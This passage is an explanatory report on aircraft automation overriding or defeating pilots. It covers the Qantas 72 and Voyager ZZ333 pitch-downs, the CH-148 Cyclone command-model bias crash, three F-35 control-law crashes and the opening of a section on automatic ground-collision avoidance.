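After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for this failure and then redesigned the algorithm. The unit's manufacturer agreed to improve its built-in fault detection. Investigators found that the unit had probably labeled one measurement as another, but they could not establish why. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have struck a chip.

A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025 also pitched down in cruise, but the official accounts describe a computer fault and no conflict with the crew. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* says the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The pitch-down probably happened as one elevator and aileron computer took over from another. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the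 NTSB text reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* attributed the event to data corruption from intense solar radiation. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) mentions only a computer malfunction as a possible contributing factor.

### The Voyager and the camera

On 9 February 2014, Voyager ZZ333 was carrying 189 passengers and nine crew from RAF Brize Norton in England to Camp Bastion in Afghanistan. It was flying on autopilot at 33,000 feet over the Black Sea. The co-pilot was in the forward galley. The captain had been using a digital camera and had left it between his armrest and the base of his sidestick.

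The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Interim Report from the Service Inquiry Investigating the Incident Involving Voyager ZZ333* (2014) reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders and the damage to the camera. One minute and 44 seconds before the dive, the captain's seat moved, and the camera pressed the stick slightly forward. When the seat moved again, the camera pushed the stick all the way forward and jammed it there.

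The captain felt weightless and was hanging in his harness. He pulled on the stick and pressed the autopilot disconnect button, but neither helped. The camera was blocking the stick, and pushing the stick that far had probably already disconnected the autopilot. On an Airbus, this button is also the takeover button, so pressing it could only have given priority to the jammed stick.

The co-pilot hit the cabin roof, made his way back into the cockpit and pulled on his own stick. Both pilots heard the "dual input" warning. The computers add the two sticks' inputs, so even a full pull could only cancel the camera's full push. To command the nose up, the co-pilot would have had to hold down his takeover button, and the interim report does not mention him doing so.

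The aircraft lost 4,440 feet in 27 seconds, descending at up to about 15,000 feet per minute, before its "self-protection system" (the report's term) began the recovery. At that rate, it would have hit the sea less than two minutes later.

Accounts differ on what saved the aircraft. Flying's *Pilot’s Personal Camera Nearly Causes Crash* says that the co-pilot regained control by pulling his stick and that the camera came free after 33 seconds. SKYbrary's *A332 MRTT, en-route, south eastern Black Sea, 2014*, a summary of the investigation, attributes the recovery to envelope protection and says that no crew intervention was effective. The timing supports SKYbrary. If both sources count from the start of the dive, the protections began the recovery about six seconds before the camera came free.

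The co-pilot's pull may still have canceled some of the nose-down command. He also called for idle thrust, which quickly reduced the speed. Freeing the camera did not start the recovery, but it let the captain use his stick again, and he leveled the aircraft at 31,000 feet.

The interim report does not identify which protection acted. It was probably high-speed protection, which raises the nose when an Airbus goes too far above its maximum speed, even if the stick is forward. SKYbrary gives the peak speed as Mach 0.9. High-speed protection would help explain why the aircraft fell so far before the protection acted, since it does nothing until the speed has built up.

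| | Qantas 72, first pitch-down | Voyager ZZ333 |
|---|---|---|
| What commanded the dive | Computers using false data | A camera against the captain's stick |
| What opposed it | The captain's stick | Envelope protection |
| Time before recovery began | About 2 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Height lost | 690 feet | 4,440 feet |
| People aboard | 315 | 198 |
| People injured | At least 119, including the second pitch-down | 32 |

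The number of injuries on the Voyager, all minor, comes from the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Sensation of Weightlessness’*. The RAF stopped flying its Voyagers for 12 days (FlightGlobal, 2014). The inquiry found no technical fault, and the interim report's only remedy is safety advice to the RAF and Airbus about objects getting stuck beside the stick.

### Hard and soft limits

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners have soft limits, which a pilot can exceed with extra force. If a pilot rolls a 777 too far, for example, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn, but the pilot can still force it and bank more steeply. FlightDeckFriend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes Boeing's principle that "the pilot is the final authority". It says Airbus uses hard limits because human error causes most airline accidents.

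The Voyager accident supports Airbus's choice of a hard limit, though not quite for Airbus's reason. The captain never meant to dive. His mistake was putting a camera where his moving seat could jam it against the stick. A soft limit treats extra force as a sign that the pilot wants to go further, but a jammed camera can also push hard. The hard limit worked because it depended on what the aircraft was doing, not on how hard the stick was being pushed. However, the accident would have been less likely on a Boeing, which has a large column in front of each pilot instead of a small stick next to an armrest.

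Qantas 72 supports Boeing's principle, since the captain was right and the computers were wrong. But a soft limit might not have helped much. The captain would have had to notice the pitch-down, pull, feel the resistance and pull harder within 1.8 seconds. Doing so might have reduced the height loss, but many people would probably still have hit the ceiling. Also, more than half of the elevator movement came from the function that counters pitch-up, and a designer might well keep that function on an aircraft with soft limits.

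The short duration also makes the hard limit easier to defend. The computers' one-second check prevented one faulty unit from holding the nose down for long. If the false value had lasted 20 seconds, the aircraft's survival could have depended on whether a pilot could override the limit. A hard limit is therefore only as safe as the checks that stop it from acting on bad data. Crews also cannot simply switch the protections off, because according to FlightDeckFriend pilots cannot select direct law, which has none.

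Airbus (2023) says that the protections in normal law remain available after any single system failure. Qantas 72 was an exception. The single failed unit first made the protections act on false data. During the second pitch-down, spikes in its data put the aircraft into alternate law, which left it without high-angle-of-attack protection for the rest of the flight. Airbus also reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. This is good evidence that recent airliners as a whole have fewer such accidents, but they differ from older ones in other ways too. The figure also does not show that hard limits are safer than soft ones, because Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among aircraft with envelope protection.

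Pilots who objected to hard limits worried mostly about a different emergency, in which the aircraft is about to hit a mountain. Airbus limits a pull-up to 2.5 g. In Aviation Today (1999), Ron Rogers, an A320 captain who worked for the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that pilots should be able to pull harder to avoid a crash. He wrote that more than 3.8 g might damage the structure, but less than hitting the ground would. The magazine cites a China Airlines Boeing 747SP whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover from a high-speed upset in 1985.

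Neither A330 accident tests this argument, because neither crew needed more than 2.5 g. Rogers is right that a pilot with a soft limit has an option that an Airbus pilot lacks. But a pilot with a hard limit can pull the stick all the way back at once, without judging how much the wings can take or how close the aircraft is to stalling. Which advantage matters more depends on how often pilots need more than 2.5 g and how often they pull too little or too much, which two accidents in cruise cannot show.

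## The Canadian Cyclone helicopter, 2020: a hidden bias built up by overriding

On 29 April 2020, a Canadian naval CH-148 Cyclone helicopter, call sign Stalker 22, dived into the Ionian Sea while turning back toward its ship. All six people on board died. The pilot was flying the turn by hand, but the flight director was still coupled. During the turn, the control law built up a nose-down command that no cockpit instrument showed, and by the end even a full pull on the stick could not overcome it.

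### The turn back to the ship

A helicopter pilot controls pitch and roll with a stick called the cyclic, which tilts the main rotor. Pulling the stick back raises the nose and slows the helicopter. The pedals swing the tail left or right. The Cyclone, built by Sikorsky, is fly-by-wire.

The crew had flown a routine surveillance mission and was returning to the frigate HMCS Fredericton to practice working with the flight deck. According to the Royal Canadian Air Force's *CH148822 Cyclone* (2021), the public summary of its flight safety investigation, the helicopter passed along the ship's port side from stern to bow, turned left to fly back, and began a final left turn behind the ship to set up its approach.

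Pilots called this last turn a "return to target". The pilot raised the nose and used the pedals to swing the tail around, according to Global News' *Canadian Forces pilots not warned about autopilot before deadly Cyclone crash*, a Canadian Press article based on a military board of inquiry's report. The maneuver took less than 20 seconds. The flight director's target airspeed was about 260 km/h (140 knots) throughout, close to the type's maximum of 287 km/h listed in the Government of Canada's *CH-148 Cyclone procurement project*.

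As the helicopter came around, the pilot pulled the cyclic back as far as it would go. The helicopter kept descending and hit the water within seconds. The board found no evidence that he had recognized the loss of control before it was too late to recover.

Investigators had good data. Janes (2020) reported that Canada's National Research Council had modeled the flight path, the attitude and the pilots' control inputs, and that the military had flown the same profile again in its Cyclone simulator. The public account explains the mechanism only in outline, because the Air Force's summary includes none of this data and does not give the height at the start of the turn, the pitch angle or the size of the bias. National Defence announced the findings in *Flight Safety Investigation Report for Stalker 22 Accident* (2021) and told journalists to request the full report from its media office.

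### How the bias built up

The Air Force named the behavior the "Command Model Attitude Bias Phenomenon". In many fly-by-wire helicopters, the control law contains a command model, which converts the pilot's inputs into a target attitude for the helicopter. The rest of the control law then moves the rotor to reach that attitude. A bias in the command model shifts the target, so the helicopter can follow it accurately and still not do what the pilot wants.

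The two military reports support this sequence:

1. The flight director was coupled in a mode that holds airspeed by changing pitch. In this mode, a helicopter that is too slow has to lower its nose to speed up.
2. The pilot raised the nose and slowed down without switching the mode off, so he and the flight director were now commanding opposite things.
3. He kept making large inputs, especially with the pedals, and the control law accumulated a nose-down bias. The board wrote that the bias grows with the number of commands a pilot makes while the flight director is coupled.
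4. At the end of the turn he needed the nose to come up. The bias had become so large that full aft cyclic did not command enough nose-up pitch to recover.

The Air Force's summary blames "excessive manual input to the pedals" but does not explain how pedal inputs turned into a pitch command. The geometry of a steep left bank may be part of the explanation. In that position, left pedal swings the nose down toward the horizon as well as left, so a pilot using a lot of it has to pull back to keep the nose up. Pulling back would add to the manual inputs against the flight director, but the summary does not say whether this happened.

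An invented example shows how the pilot could have had control for most of the turn and then lost it. Suppose pulling the cyclic fully back commands 20 degrees nose-up, and the nose-down bias grows by 1.5 degrees every second. After *t* seconds, the most the pilot can command is 20 − 1.5*t* degrees, which is 8 degrees after 8 seconds and 2 degrees after 12. After 16 seconds it is −4, so even with the cyclic fully back, the command is nose-down. A pilot who needs only a few degrees of nose-up for the first 10 seconds can get them, but has to keep moving the cyclic a little further back.

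The Cyclone's bias built up in the software, whereas the trim build-up at Nagoya left a physical stabilizer out of position. The Air Force found that the cyclic could not recover the aircraft "without deselection of the flight director mode", which implies that the rotor could still have raised the nose but the control law prevented the pilot from using it to do so.

### The button nobody pressed

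The pilot could disengage the flight director by pressing a single button on the cyclic. If he had done so before raising the nose, the flight director would not have opposed him or built up a bias. Pressing it at the end of the turn should have restored the stick's full effect, though the helicopter was perhaps too close to the water by then for that to help. The board of inquiry said only that the crash might have been averted if he had switched the flight director off during the turn.

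He had little reason to do so. The manuals did not explicitly tell pilots to switch the flight director off before a maneuver like this one, and the Air Force found their sections on automation incomplete and possibly misleading. Pilots commonly overrode a coupled flight director on the Cyclone, and as far as they knew it was harmless. The display showed that the flight director was engaged, but National Defence said it may not have made this noticeable enough.

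The design of the stick may also have contributed. One contributor to *Helicopter missing in the Med*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, wrote that the Cyclone's cyclic stick springs back to center like an Airbus sidestick and does not move when the autopilot makes an input. On some other fly-by-wire helicopters, such as the NH90, the stick moves with the autopilot. Another contributor, who claimed to have presented Sikorsky's design to the FAA, replied that moving sticks had shown no clear benefit in experimental helicopters. They argued that a pilot who has pulled against an airspeed mode and then lets go reacts to the nose dropping, not to the stick moving.

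Both contributors were anonymous, and the one who criticized this kind of stick most persistently said he was not linking it to the accident. A moving stick would have pressed forward against the pilot's hand during the turn, but a pilot who feels resistance from the automation will not necessarily switch it off. The first officer at Nagoya felt strong resistance in his column and pushed harder.

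The other pilot might have caught the problem if the pilot flying had said he was overriding the flight director, but he did not mention it and nobody asked. The flight safety investigation attributed this to ineffective crew resource management, meaning how a crew communicates and shares its work. But the board of inquiry concluded that the crew "flew well together" and that the co-pilot had shown good awareness of the situation. The two judgments can be reconciled, because crews who routinely override the flight director have no reason to announce it, and a co-pilot who had heard the announcement would still not have known about the bias.

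### Why no test had found it

The Air Force determined that the flight control system had been "designed and certified in accordance with applicable specifications". However, certification testing had not covered what would happen if a pilot overrode the flight director for more than a moment in certain complex situations. According to the board, the Cyclone's designers never intended pilots to override the flight director for long periods, "and therefore this was never tested" (quoted in Reynolds, 2021, *Software issue contributed to naval helicopter crash that killed six*).

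That reasoning would hold if pilots used the helicopter only as its designers intended, but the military knew they did not. The Statement of Operating Intent, which set out how Canada meant to operate the Cyclone, did not list the return-to-target turn, and no standard procedure described it. Other crews in the maritime helicopter community were flying it anyway. A test team working from the official documents would have had no reason to try the turn, let alone with an airspeed mode coupled.

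The summary's phrase "excessive manual input" is odd for the same reason. Nobody had told the pilots how much pedal input was excessive in a maneuver that the manuals did not describe.

National Defence said the bias develops only in "a very specific and narrow set of circumstances". In the same news release, the Air Force's director of flight safety, Brigadier-General John Alexander, said the accident "could have happened to any other crew on any other day". Both statements can be true. The accident required a particular mode, large inputs on more than one control and a long enough override, all close to the water, but each of these was normal for a crew working around a ship.

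Sikorsky and Canada had time to look for the bias. The Cyclone first flew in 2008, and their joint flight test program did not end until September 2020, five months after the accident. Reynolds reports that a Cyclone suddenly dropped several hundred feet during a test flight in 2017, that defective software was blamed, and that crews were then forbidden to fly certain maneuvers. Nothing published connects that drop with the attitude bias, but it was a reason to look harder at how the control laws behaved in unusual maneuvers.

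The Air Force said that none of the manufacturer, the airworthiness authorities or the aircrews knew about the bias before the accident. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot who then ran the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, reviewed the flight safety report and called the problem foreseeable. She was concerned that airworthiness certification had not caught it, according to CTV News' *Software fix following naval helicopter crash not complete one year after report*.

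Sikorsky may well not have known how large the bias could become, but Cummings is right that somebody should have found out. Exactly how pedal and cyclic inputs accumulated in the command model was probably hard to predict on paper. It was much easier to ask what happens when a pilot keeps overriding a coupled mode, and the Nagoya investigation and the FAA's 2006 rule had already raised that question for airplanes.

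### Disconnect the flight director or remove the bias?

The two military investigations proposed different remedies. The board of inquiry, which signed its report in November 2020, made six recommendations, five of them about better training. It also asked the military to consider a design change that would disengage the flight director automatically, for example when a pilot overrode it in several axes or for a long time.

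The flight safety investigators did not agree with that recommendation, according to a senior military source quoted by Global News. They thought an automatic disconnect could create a new danger if the pilot believed the flight director was still working. For instance, a crew approaching a ship at night might expect it to be holding their speed. The investigators wanted pilots trained to press the button almost immediately whenever the helicopter did not respond as expected, and they wanted Sikorsky to deal with the bias in the software. The source hoped to "eliminate this from the software altogether", but warned that changing one part of the control law could cause problems elsewhere.

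By June 2022 Sikorsky and the Defence Department had agreed on a solution. The department told the Canadian Press that it would include an "automatic disconnect function" in case an unsafe condition arose, and warnings with new colors, different wording and flashing lights. It would also give pilots "greater latitude" to maneuver safely while overriding the flight director.

Greg Jamieson, a University of Toronto professor who studies how people work with automation, objected that the description did not directly address the bias. As he understood it, Sikorsky would add new automation to decide when the pilot's commands should override the flight director. He called setting those bounds "a very challenging problem".

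In the invented example above, if the pilot needs 5 degrees of nose-up command to recover, the bias cancels that command after 10 seconds, so the flight director has to disconnect sooner. But pilots were used to overriding the flight director, and most of those overrides caused no harm. If it disconnected after three seconds, it might do so many times during ordinary flying, and each time pilots would have to notice that the helicopter was no longer holding its speed. A longer delay would cause fewer unexpected disconnects but would let the bias grow. The bias also depends on how much the pilot moves the controls, so no single time limit would suit every maneuver.

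Limiting the bias itself would avoid much of this. If the bias in the example were capped at 10 degrees, a full pull would leave the pilot with 10 degrees of nose-up command however long the override lasted, and the software would not have to work out what the pilot intended. Boeing adopted this kind of limit for MCAS after the two 737 MAX accidents. The Defence Department's "greater latitude" may refer to something similar, which would make Jamieson's criticism much weaker, but the department did not explain the phrase. A disconnect would still be a useful backup, especially with a clear warning, but on its own it would leave the pilot's control dependent on a threshold that Sikorsky might set wrongly.

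### A fix without a date

The Air Force lifted its pause on Cyclone flying on 16 June 2020, seven weeks after the accident and long before anyone had agreed on a software change. It banned the return-to-target turn and taught crews how the bias arises, how to avoid it and how to recover from it. For the time being, safety depended mainly on pilots remembering to press the button, much as the first 737 MAX directive had depended on pilots using the cutout switches. The ban gave Cyclone crews some extra protection by removing the one maneuver known to have produced a fatal bias.

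Cummings did not think this was enough. In a July 2021 interview carried by CTV News and Canadian Manufacturing's *Fix to software problem behind naval helicopter crash needed 'forthwith'*, she said another death was very likely if the military did not fix the problem, and that she would stop everyone from using the autopilot until it did. The military replied that it and Sikorsky had looked thoroughly for ways similar problems might arise and had concluded that the aircraft was safe. It called the software change "a very high priority modification".

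Progress was still slow. The department expected a full proposal for modifying the fleet by the end of summer 2022. Nearly three years after the crash, Sikorsky had submitted an initial plan but no cost or schedule had been set, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Ottawa still investigating software problem that led to military helicopter crash*. The change fell outside Canada's $9-billion contract, signed in 2004, for 28 Cyclones and their maintenance. Canada had agreed to pay for the change, and Sikorsky was waiting for a new contract.

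The flight safety investigators could not speed this up. The Royal Canadian Air Force's *Flight Safety Investigation reports* explains that their directorate has "no executive authority" to order the measures it recommends. Air Force commanders had accepted the recommendations in 2021, so the delay came from engineering and contracts rather than disagreement about whether to act.

It is unclear whether the fleet has the change today. According to the government's project page, last updated in August 2025, all the Cyclones serving aboard ships have been in their final configuration, Block 2.1, since summer 2024. The page does not mention the flight-control change. Being in Block 2.1 does not show that a helicopter has the change, because the Air Force accepted the first helicopter in that configuration in November 2020, before the flight safety investigation was complete.

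On 6 October 2026, a Cyclone's rotor blades struck its tail as it landed on a frigate in the Norwegian Sea. Investigators have so far found no technical problem, according to the Royal Canadian Air Force's *CH148813 Cyclone* (2026). On 26 October, another Cyclone lost power on takeoff in Vancouver, and the Air Force suspended Cyclone flights until 29 October, according to *Two October Incidents Underscore Ongoing Challenges for Canada's Cyclone Helicopter Fleet* (2026). Nobody was hurt in either incident, and neither account connects them with the attitude bias.

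## Two F-35 crashes in which the control law stopped answering the pilot

An F-35A fighter crashed while landing at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, on 19 May 2020, and another crashed at Eielson Air Force Base, Alaska, on 28 January 2025. Both pilots ejected and survived. At Eglin, the tail held the nose down while the pilot pulled the stick fully back. At Eielson, the control law switched to its ground mode while the aircraft was in the air. Neither crash involved an autopilot flying toward its own target.

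### Why the F-35 has no manual fallback

The pilots at Nagoya could have switched off the autopilot and flown with the column and trim wheel. An F-35 pilot has no such option, because the stick works only through the control law.

Designers make many fighters unstable in pitch to make them more agile. If a gust raises the nose of a stable aircraft, the tail pushes it back down. On an unstable one, the nose keeps rising, faster and faster, unless the tail moves to counter it. If a disturbance doubles every half second, one degree becomes 16 degrees in two seconds, enough to stall many wings. Computers can make the small, constant corrections that prevent this, but a pilot can't make them quickly enough, so connecting the stick directly to the tail would be of little use.

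The F-35's control law uses nonlinear dynamic inversion. The computer starts with the motion the pilot requests and uses equations describing the aircraft to calculate the control-surface positions that should produce it. Slides from Lockheed Martin show that the structure includes an onboard model of the airframe and engine. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Nonlinear Multivariable Flight Control* (2019), Honeywell and Lockheed Martin developed the method under contracts from NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and first applied it to the experimental X-35 and X-38.

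The model's inputs include speed, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip, weight and center of gravity, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023) on a third F-35A crash, at Hill Air Force Base, Utah, in October 2022. The model uses them to estimate how strongly each surface will act and how the aircraft will respond. If the inputs are wrong, the computer can solve its equations correctly and still move the surfaces the wrong way.

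The law also has modes. Lowering the landing gear switches it from "up and away" to "power approach", which is for takeoff and landing. The law then uses weight-on-wheels sensors on the landing gear to determine whether the aircraft is on the ground.

The ground mode exists because the aircraft can't move freely with its wheels on the runway. If a law made for flight commanded a wing down while both main wheels were on the runway, the wing couldn't drop, and the law would keep moving the control surfaces further to correct an error it couldn't remove. A ground law leaves out these corrections, but an unstable aircraft needs them in the air. The computer therefore has to change modes at about the moment the wheels touch or leave the runway, when the aircraft is low and there is little time to recover from a mistake.

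### Eglin: five seconds from touchdown to ejection

The Eglin pilot was landing at night after a training flight. He had set the F-35's speed hold to 202 knots and left it engaged. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the Air Force's investigation, reported that this was 50 knots too fast and that the approach was also too shallow. Speed hold automatically keeps the airspeed the pilot last chose, even if it is wrong for landing. Another automatic thrust function, the approach power compensator, adjusts the engine to maintain proper landing conditions.

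Lift grows with the square of airspeed. At 202 knots instead of about 152, a wing at the same angle of attack produces about 1.77 times as much lift (202 ÷ 152, squared). The aircraft therefore reached the runway with its nose lower than usual and with plenty of lift to become airborne again.

The accident board's reconstruction covers about five seconds:

1. The main wheels touched down, and the nose dropped hard onto the nose wheel.
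2. The aircraft bounced. The pilot tried to restore a landing attitude, but his stick movements fell out of step with the pitching of the aircraft.
3. With each bounce, the weight-on-wheels signal changed and the control law switched between its air and ground modes. The tail was moving as fast as its actuators allowed.
4. About two seconds after touchdown, the pilot pulled the stick fully back and held it there. About a second later he selected full afterburner, to take off again.
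5. The stabilizers stayed in a nose-down position for the three seconds that he held the stick back. He let go of it and ejected.

Unlike an airliner, the F-35 has no separate elevators. Each horizontal stabilizer pivots as a whole to control pitch. With the stabilizers fixed nose-down, the pilot had no other effective way to raise the nose.

### How an actuator falls behind

An actuator can move a control surface only so fast. When the control law commands a faster movement, the actuator moves at its maximum speed and lags behind the command, a condition called rate saturation.

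Suppose a hypothetical tail can move no faster than 60 degrees per second. The computer commands it to swing smoothly from 20 degrees one way to 20 degrees the other and back, once a second. Each swing covers 40 degrees in half a second, but the tail can move only 30 degrees in that time, so it settles into a smaller swing of 15 degrees each way. The tail also reverses about 0.12 seconds after the command does, because it keeps moving in its original direction until the returning command passes its position.

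Even during such a short delay, the disturbance grows in an unstable aircraft. The correction then has to be larger, which requires the actuator to move faster when it is already at its maximum speed. A pilot who moves the stick harder because the aircraft seems slow to respond makes the saturation worse.

Saturation explains why a tail might lag during the first bounces, but it does not by itself explain why the stabilizers then stayed put for three seconds. Even a slow actuator should eventually reach the commanded position, and at the hypothetical rate of 60 degrees per second, it could move 180 degrees in that time. Some part of the control law must still have been commanding nose-down or canceling the pilot's input.

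One common cause of this is windup. Many control laws add up the difference between what the pilot wants and what the aircraft is doing, and increase the command until the difference disappears. If the actuator is saturated or the wheels are on the ground, the difference remains and the total keeps growing. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface doesn't follow until the computer has reduced the old total. This may have happened at Eglin, but the board's finding that the tail surfaces were "conflicting" with the pilot would also fit other faults in the mode switching.

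### The fast landing and the faulty logic

The board blamed the crash on the landing speed and on the tail working against the pilot's efforts to recover. It also cited the pilot's helmet display, the oxygen system and ineffective simulator training as contributing factors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The speed was clearly the pilot's mistake. At a normal speed the aircraft would probably not have bounced like this, and nobody would have discovered the logic problem that night. His first stick movements may also have contributed to the pitching.

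But the second cause deserves more weight than its place in the list suggests. Pilots sometimes land too fast and bounce, and the usual remedy is to add power and fly away. An F-35 at 202 knots has more than enough speed to do that. After landing too fast, the pilot pulled back and selected afterburner within about three seconds of touching down. The aircraft should have taken off again, but the control logic prevented it.

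The pilot could not have known about the logic. The board found that the manuals did not describe it and that test pilots had not covered it. The simulator did not reproduce how the real aircraft behaved in this kind of landing. The Cyclone's certification had a similar gap, but its designers could argue that pilots were not supposed to fly that way. Every aircraft, however, has to be able to survive a bounced landing, and a test program can produce one on purpose, starting with small bounces and working up.

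### Eielson: ice in the landing gear

Water in the hydraulic fluid caused the Eielson crash when it froze and made the landing gear malfunction, according to The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025). The board found that about a third of the fluid in the nose gear and the right main gear was water, when there should have been none. Poor control of the stored fluid and mistakes in servicing the aircraft had let the water in.

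It was about 0°F (−18°C) when the aircraft left its shelter at 10:42 a.m. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska*, it then stood outside for 40 minutes while the crews of five other F-35s dealt with minor faults. The pilot had 555 hours in the F-35 and nearly 1,700 in the A-10 attack jet.

After takeoff the nose gear did not retract properly. The pilot lowered it again, but the nose wheel was now turned about 17 degrees to the left, which could make the aircraft swerve off the runway on landing. He stayed near the base and spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with Lockheed Martin engineers, including specialists in software, flight safety and landing gear.

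They decided to try a touch-and-go, in which the aircraft lands briefly and takes off again. They hoped contact with the runway would straighten the wheel. The pilot made two, but neither straightened it.

The landings did, however, compress the main landing-gear struts, the telescoping legs that shorten under the aircraft's weight and extend when the wheels leave the ground. After the second touch-and-go, ice kept the main struts from extending fully, so the weight-on-wheels sensors still indicated that the aircraft was on the ground as it climbed away. The control law changed to its ground mode, the aircraft became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected. The loss was $196.5 million.

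### When all the sensors are wrong together

On Qantas 72, the computers had two good angle-of-attack readings to compare with the bad one. In the Eielson crash, all the weight-on-wheels sensors that the computers treated as valid gave the same wrong reading, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

Redundancy works well only when sensors fail independently. If three sensors each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong at the same time about once in a billion. But ice can hold several struts down at once, so the chance of a unanimous false reading is roughly the chance of flying in severe cold with water in the struts' fluid, which is far higher.

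Data from a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, would have helped, because an aircraft a few hundred feet up cannot have its weight on its wheels. Airspeed is less useful, because the Eglin aircraft was on the runway at 202 knots. Designers would also have to decide what happens if the altimeter fails, since staying in the flight law after a real landing could be dangerous too. Still, staying in the flight law a moment too long on the runway seems much less risky than entering the ground law in the air.

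In April 2024, nine months before the crash, Lockheed Martin had told users in a maintenance newsletter that extreme cold could affect these sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. The board concluded that if the people on the call had consulted that guidance, they would probably have recommended a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. It listed their decision-making among the contributing factors.

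That criticism is partly fair, because the engineers had 50 minutes and the information existed. But they were looking for a way to straighten a nose wheel, and nothing about a crooked wheel suggests that the next takeoff might disable the flight controls. For the newsletter's warning to help, someone had to remember it while dealing with a different fault.

The contamination was not confined to one aircraft. Nine days after the crash, another F-35 at Eielson had a similar icing problem in flight, but it landed safely.

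### Hill: false air data with the same result

The Hill crash, on 19 October 2022, also began with a control law acting on false information about the flight, though it involved no change of mode. It was the second accident to destroy an Air Force F-35A, according to Defense News' *Software glitch during turbulence caused Air Force F-35 crash in Utah* (2023).

The aircraft was the third of four to land, and it flew through the turbulent wake of those ahead for about three seconds. The wake disrupted the readings from the probes on both sides of the nose. The software stopped using the left probe. The right probe's readings went in and out of the accepted range, and each time the software switched between its primary and backup sources of air data.

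To prevent the controls from jerking at a switch, the software added a correction to the onboard model and let it fade over about four seconds. This works for a single switch, but the U.S. Air Force report explains that several came so close together that the corrections added up before they could fade. Suppose each switch adds 10 degrees in the same direction, and each correction fades at a steady rate over four seconds. With a switch every half second, the total after three seconds is almost 44 degrees. In the actual accident, the software's estimate of the angle of attack differed from the real one by more than 40 degrees.

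A simplified version of dynamic inversion shows why that error was fatal. In an unstable aircraft, a higher angle of attack pushes the nose up harder. Call this effect *a* × *α*, where *α* is the angle of attack. To produce the pitch acceleration the pilot wants, the computer cancels the effect using its own estimate of the angle:

tail's contribution = wanted acceleration − *a* × estimated *α*

The aircraft adds the real effect, so the result is

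actual acceleration = wanted acceleration + *a* × (real *α* − estimated *α*)

If the estimate is right, the last term is zero and the pilot gets what the stick commands. If *a* is 1 per second squared and a full pull commands 30 degrees per second squared, an estimate 10 degrees too high leaves the pilot with 20 degrees per second squared. An estimate 40 degrees too high leaves −10, so the nose goes down while the pilot holds the stick fully back. A real control law also measures the aircraft's rotation and corrects some of this, and real aerodynamics are more complicated at large angles, but the error still uses up control that the pilot needs.

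The first warning, of degraded air data, appeared at 18:08:29 local time. The pilot found that the aircraft was not responding properly and selected full afterburner a second later. At 18:08:33 the aircraft banked sharply left. It was out of control by 18:08:34, and the pilot ejected at 18:08:36, about 200 feet above the ground. A test pilot watching from below saw the tail, flaps and rudders making huge movements, probably at their rate limits, so the Hill aircraft's actuators may also have been saturated.

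The board also blamed the pilot for following too closely. Recorder data showed that he was about 3,600 feet behind the aircraft ahead, when local rules called for 9,000. More distance might well have prevented the crash. But the rule was meant to keep wakes from rolling aircraft near the ground, and nobody knew that a wake could corrupt the F-35's air data, which had not happened in more than 600,000 flight hours.

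Investigators reproduced the loss of control in Hill's simulator by feeding in the same pattern of probe failures, without any wake. The simulated aircraft went out of control on every attempt, with no apparent warning until it was too late. The loss of control was more violent when the pilots tried harder to prevent it.

### Nothing to disconnect

At Nagoya and on the Cyclone, the automation had its own target, and switching it off early enough would have ended the conflict. The F-35's control law had no such target. It was supposed to carry out the pilot's commands, and it failed because it could not move the control surfaces in time, was in the wrong mode or was using a wrong estimate of how the aircraft was flying. Switching it off would have left the pilot with an unstable aircraft and a stick that no longer moved the control surfaces. Automatic ground-collision avoidance does not get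 around these failures, because it flies its recovery through the same control law.

The two mechanisms also need different fixes. A short delay before each mode change might have stopped the control law from toggling during the Eglin bounces, but it would not have helped at Eielson, where the false signal was steady. An altimeter check would have caught the Eielson error but would have had little to correct at Eglin, because the sensors there were detecting real contacts with the runway.

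It is unclear whether Lockheed Martin has since changed the logic involved in any of the three crashes. The Air Force's public accident boards establish the facts and preserve evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action, and the Hill report recommends no change to the software. The report describes the F-35's written guidance on wakes as insufficient. F-16 pilots had to leave at least 6,000 feet between aircraft in light winds, while the F-35 manual required at least 3,000 feet, and more whenever pilots expected a wake.

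## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: a military system that takes control and gives it back

The F-16 and F-35 carry software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control a few seconds later. Its designers expected conflicts with the pilot, who may still be moving the stick when the system takes over, so they had to decide in advance which stick movements the aircraft should respond to.

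The system is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, the military's term for accidents in which a pilot who is distracted, disoriented or unconscious lets a working aircraft hit the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012), a paper from Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes a quarter of the fighters the US Air Force lost over forty years to these accidents. The Air Force tried warnings first. They had to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. More training did not help, and experienced pilots crashed this way as often as others.

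An early version of Auto GCAS flew in the mid-1980s to protect test pilots during research on automated attack maneuvers. It used a radar altimeter, which measured only the height above the ground directly below. From 1992 the system used a stored terrain map, so it could also detect a mountain ahead. Auto GCAS now has a similar protective role on jets flown by AI.

### Predicting the recovery

Griffin and colleagues describe a calculation that the software repeats continually in flight:

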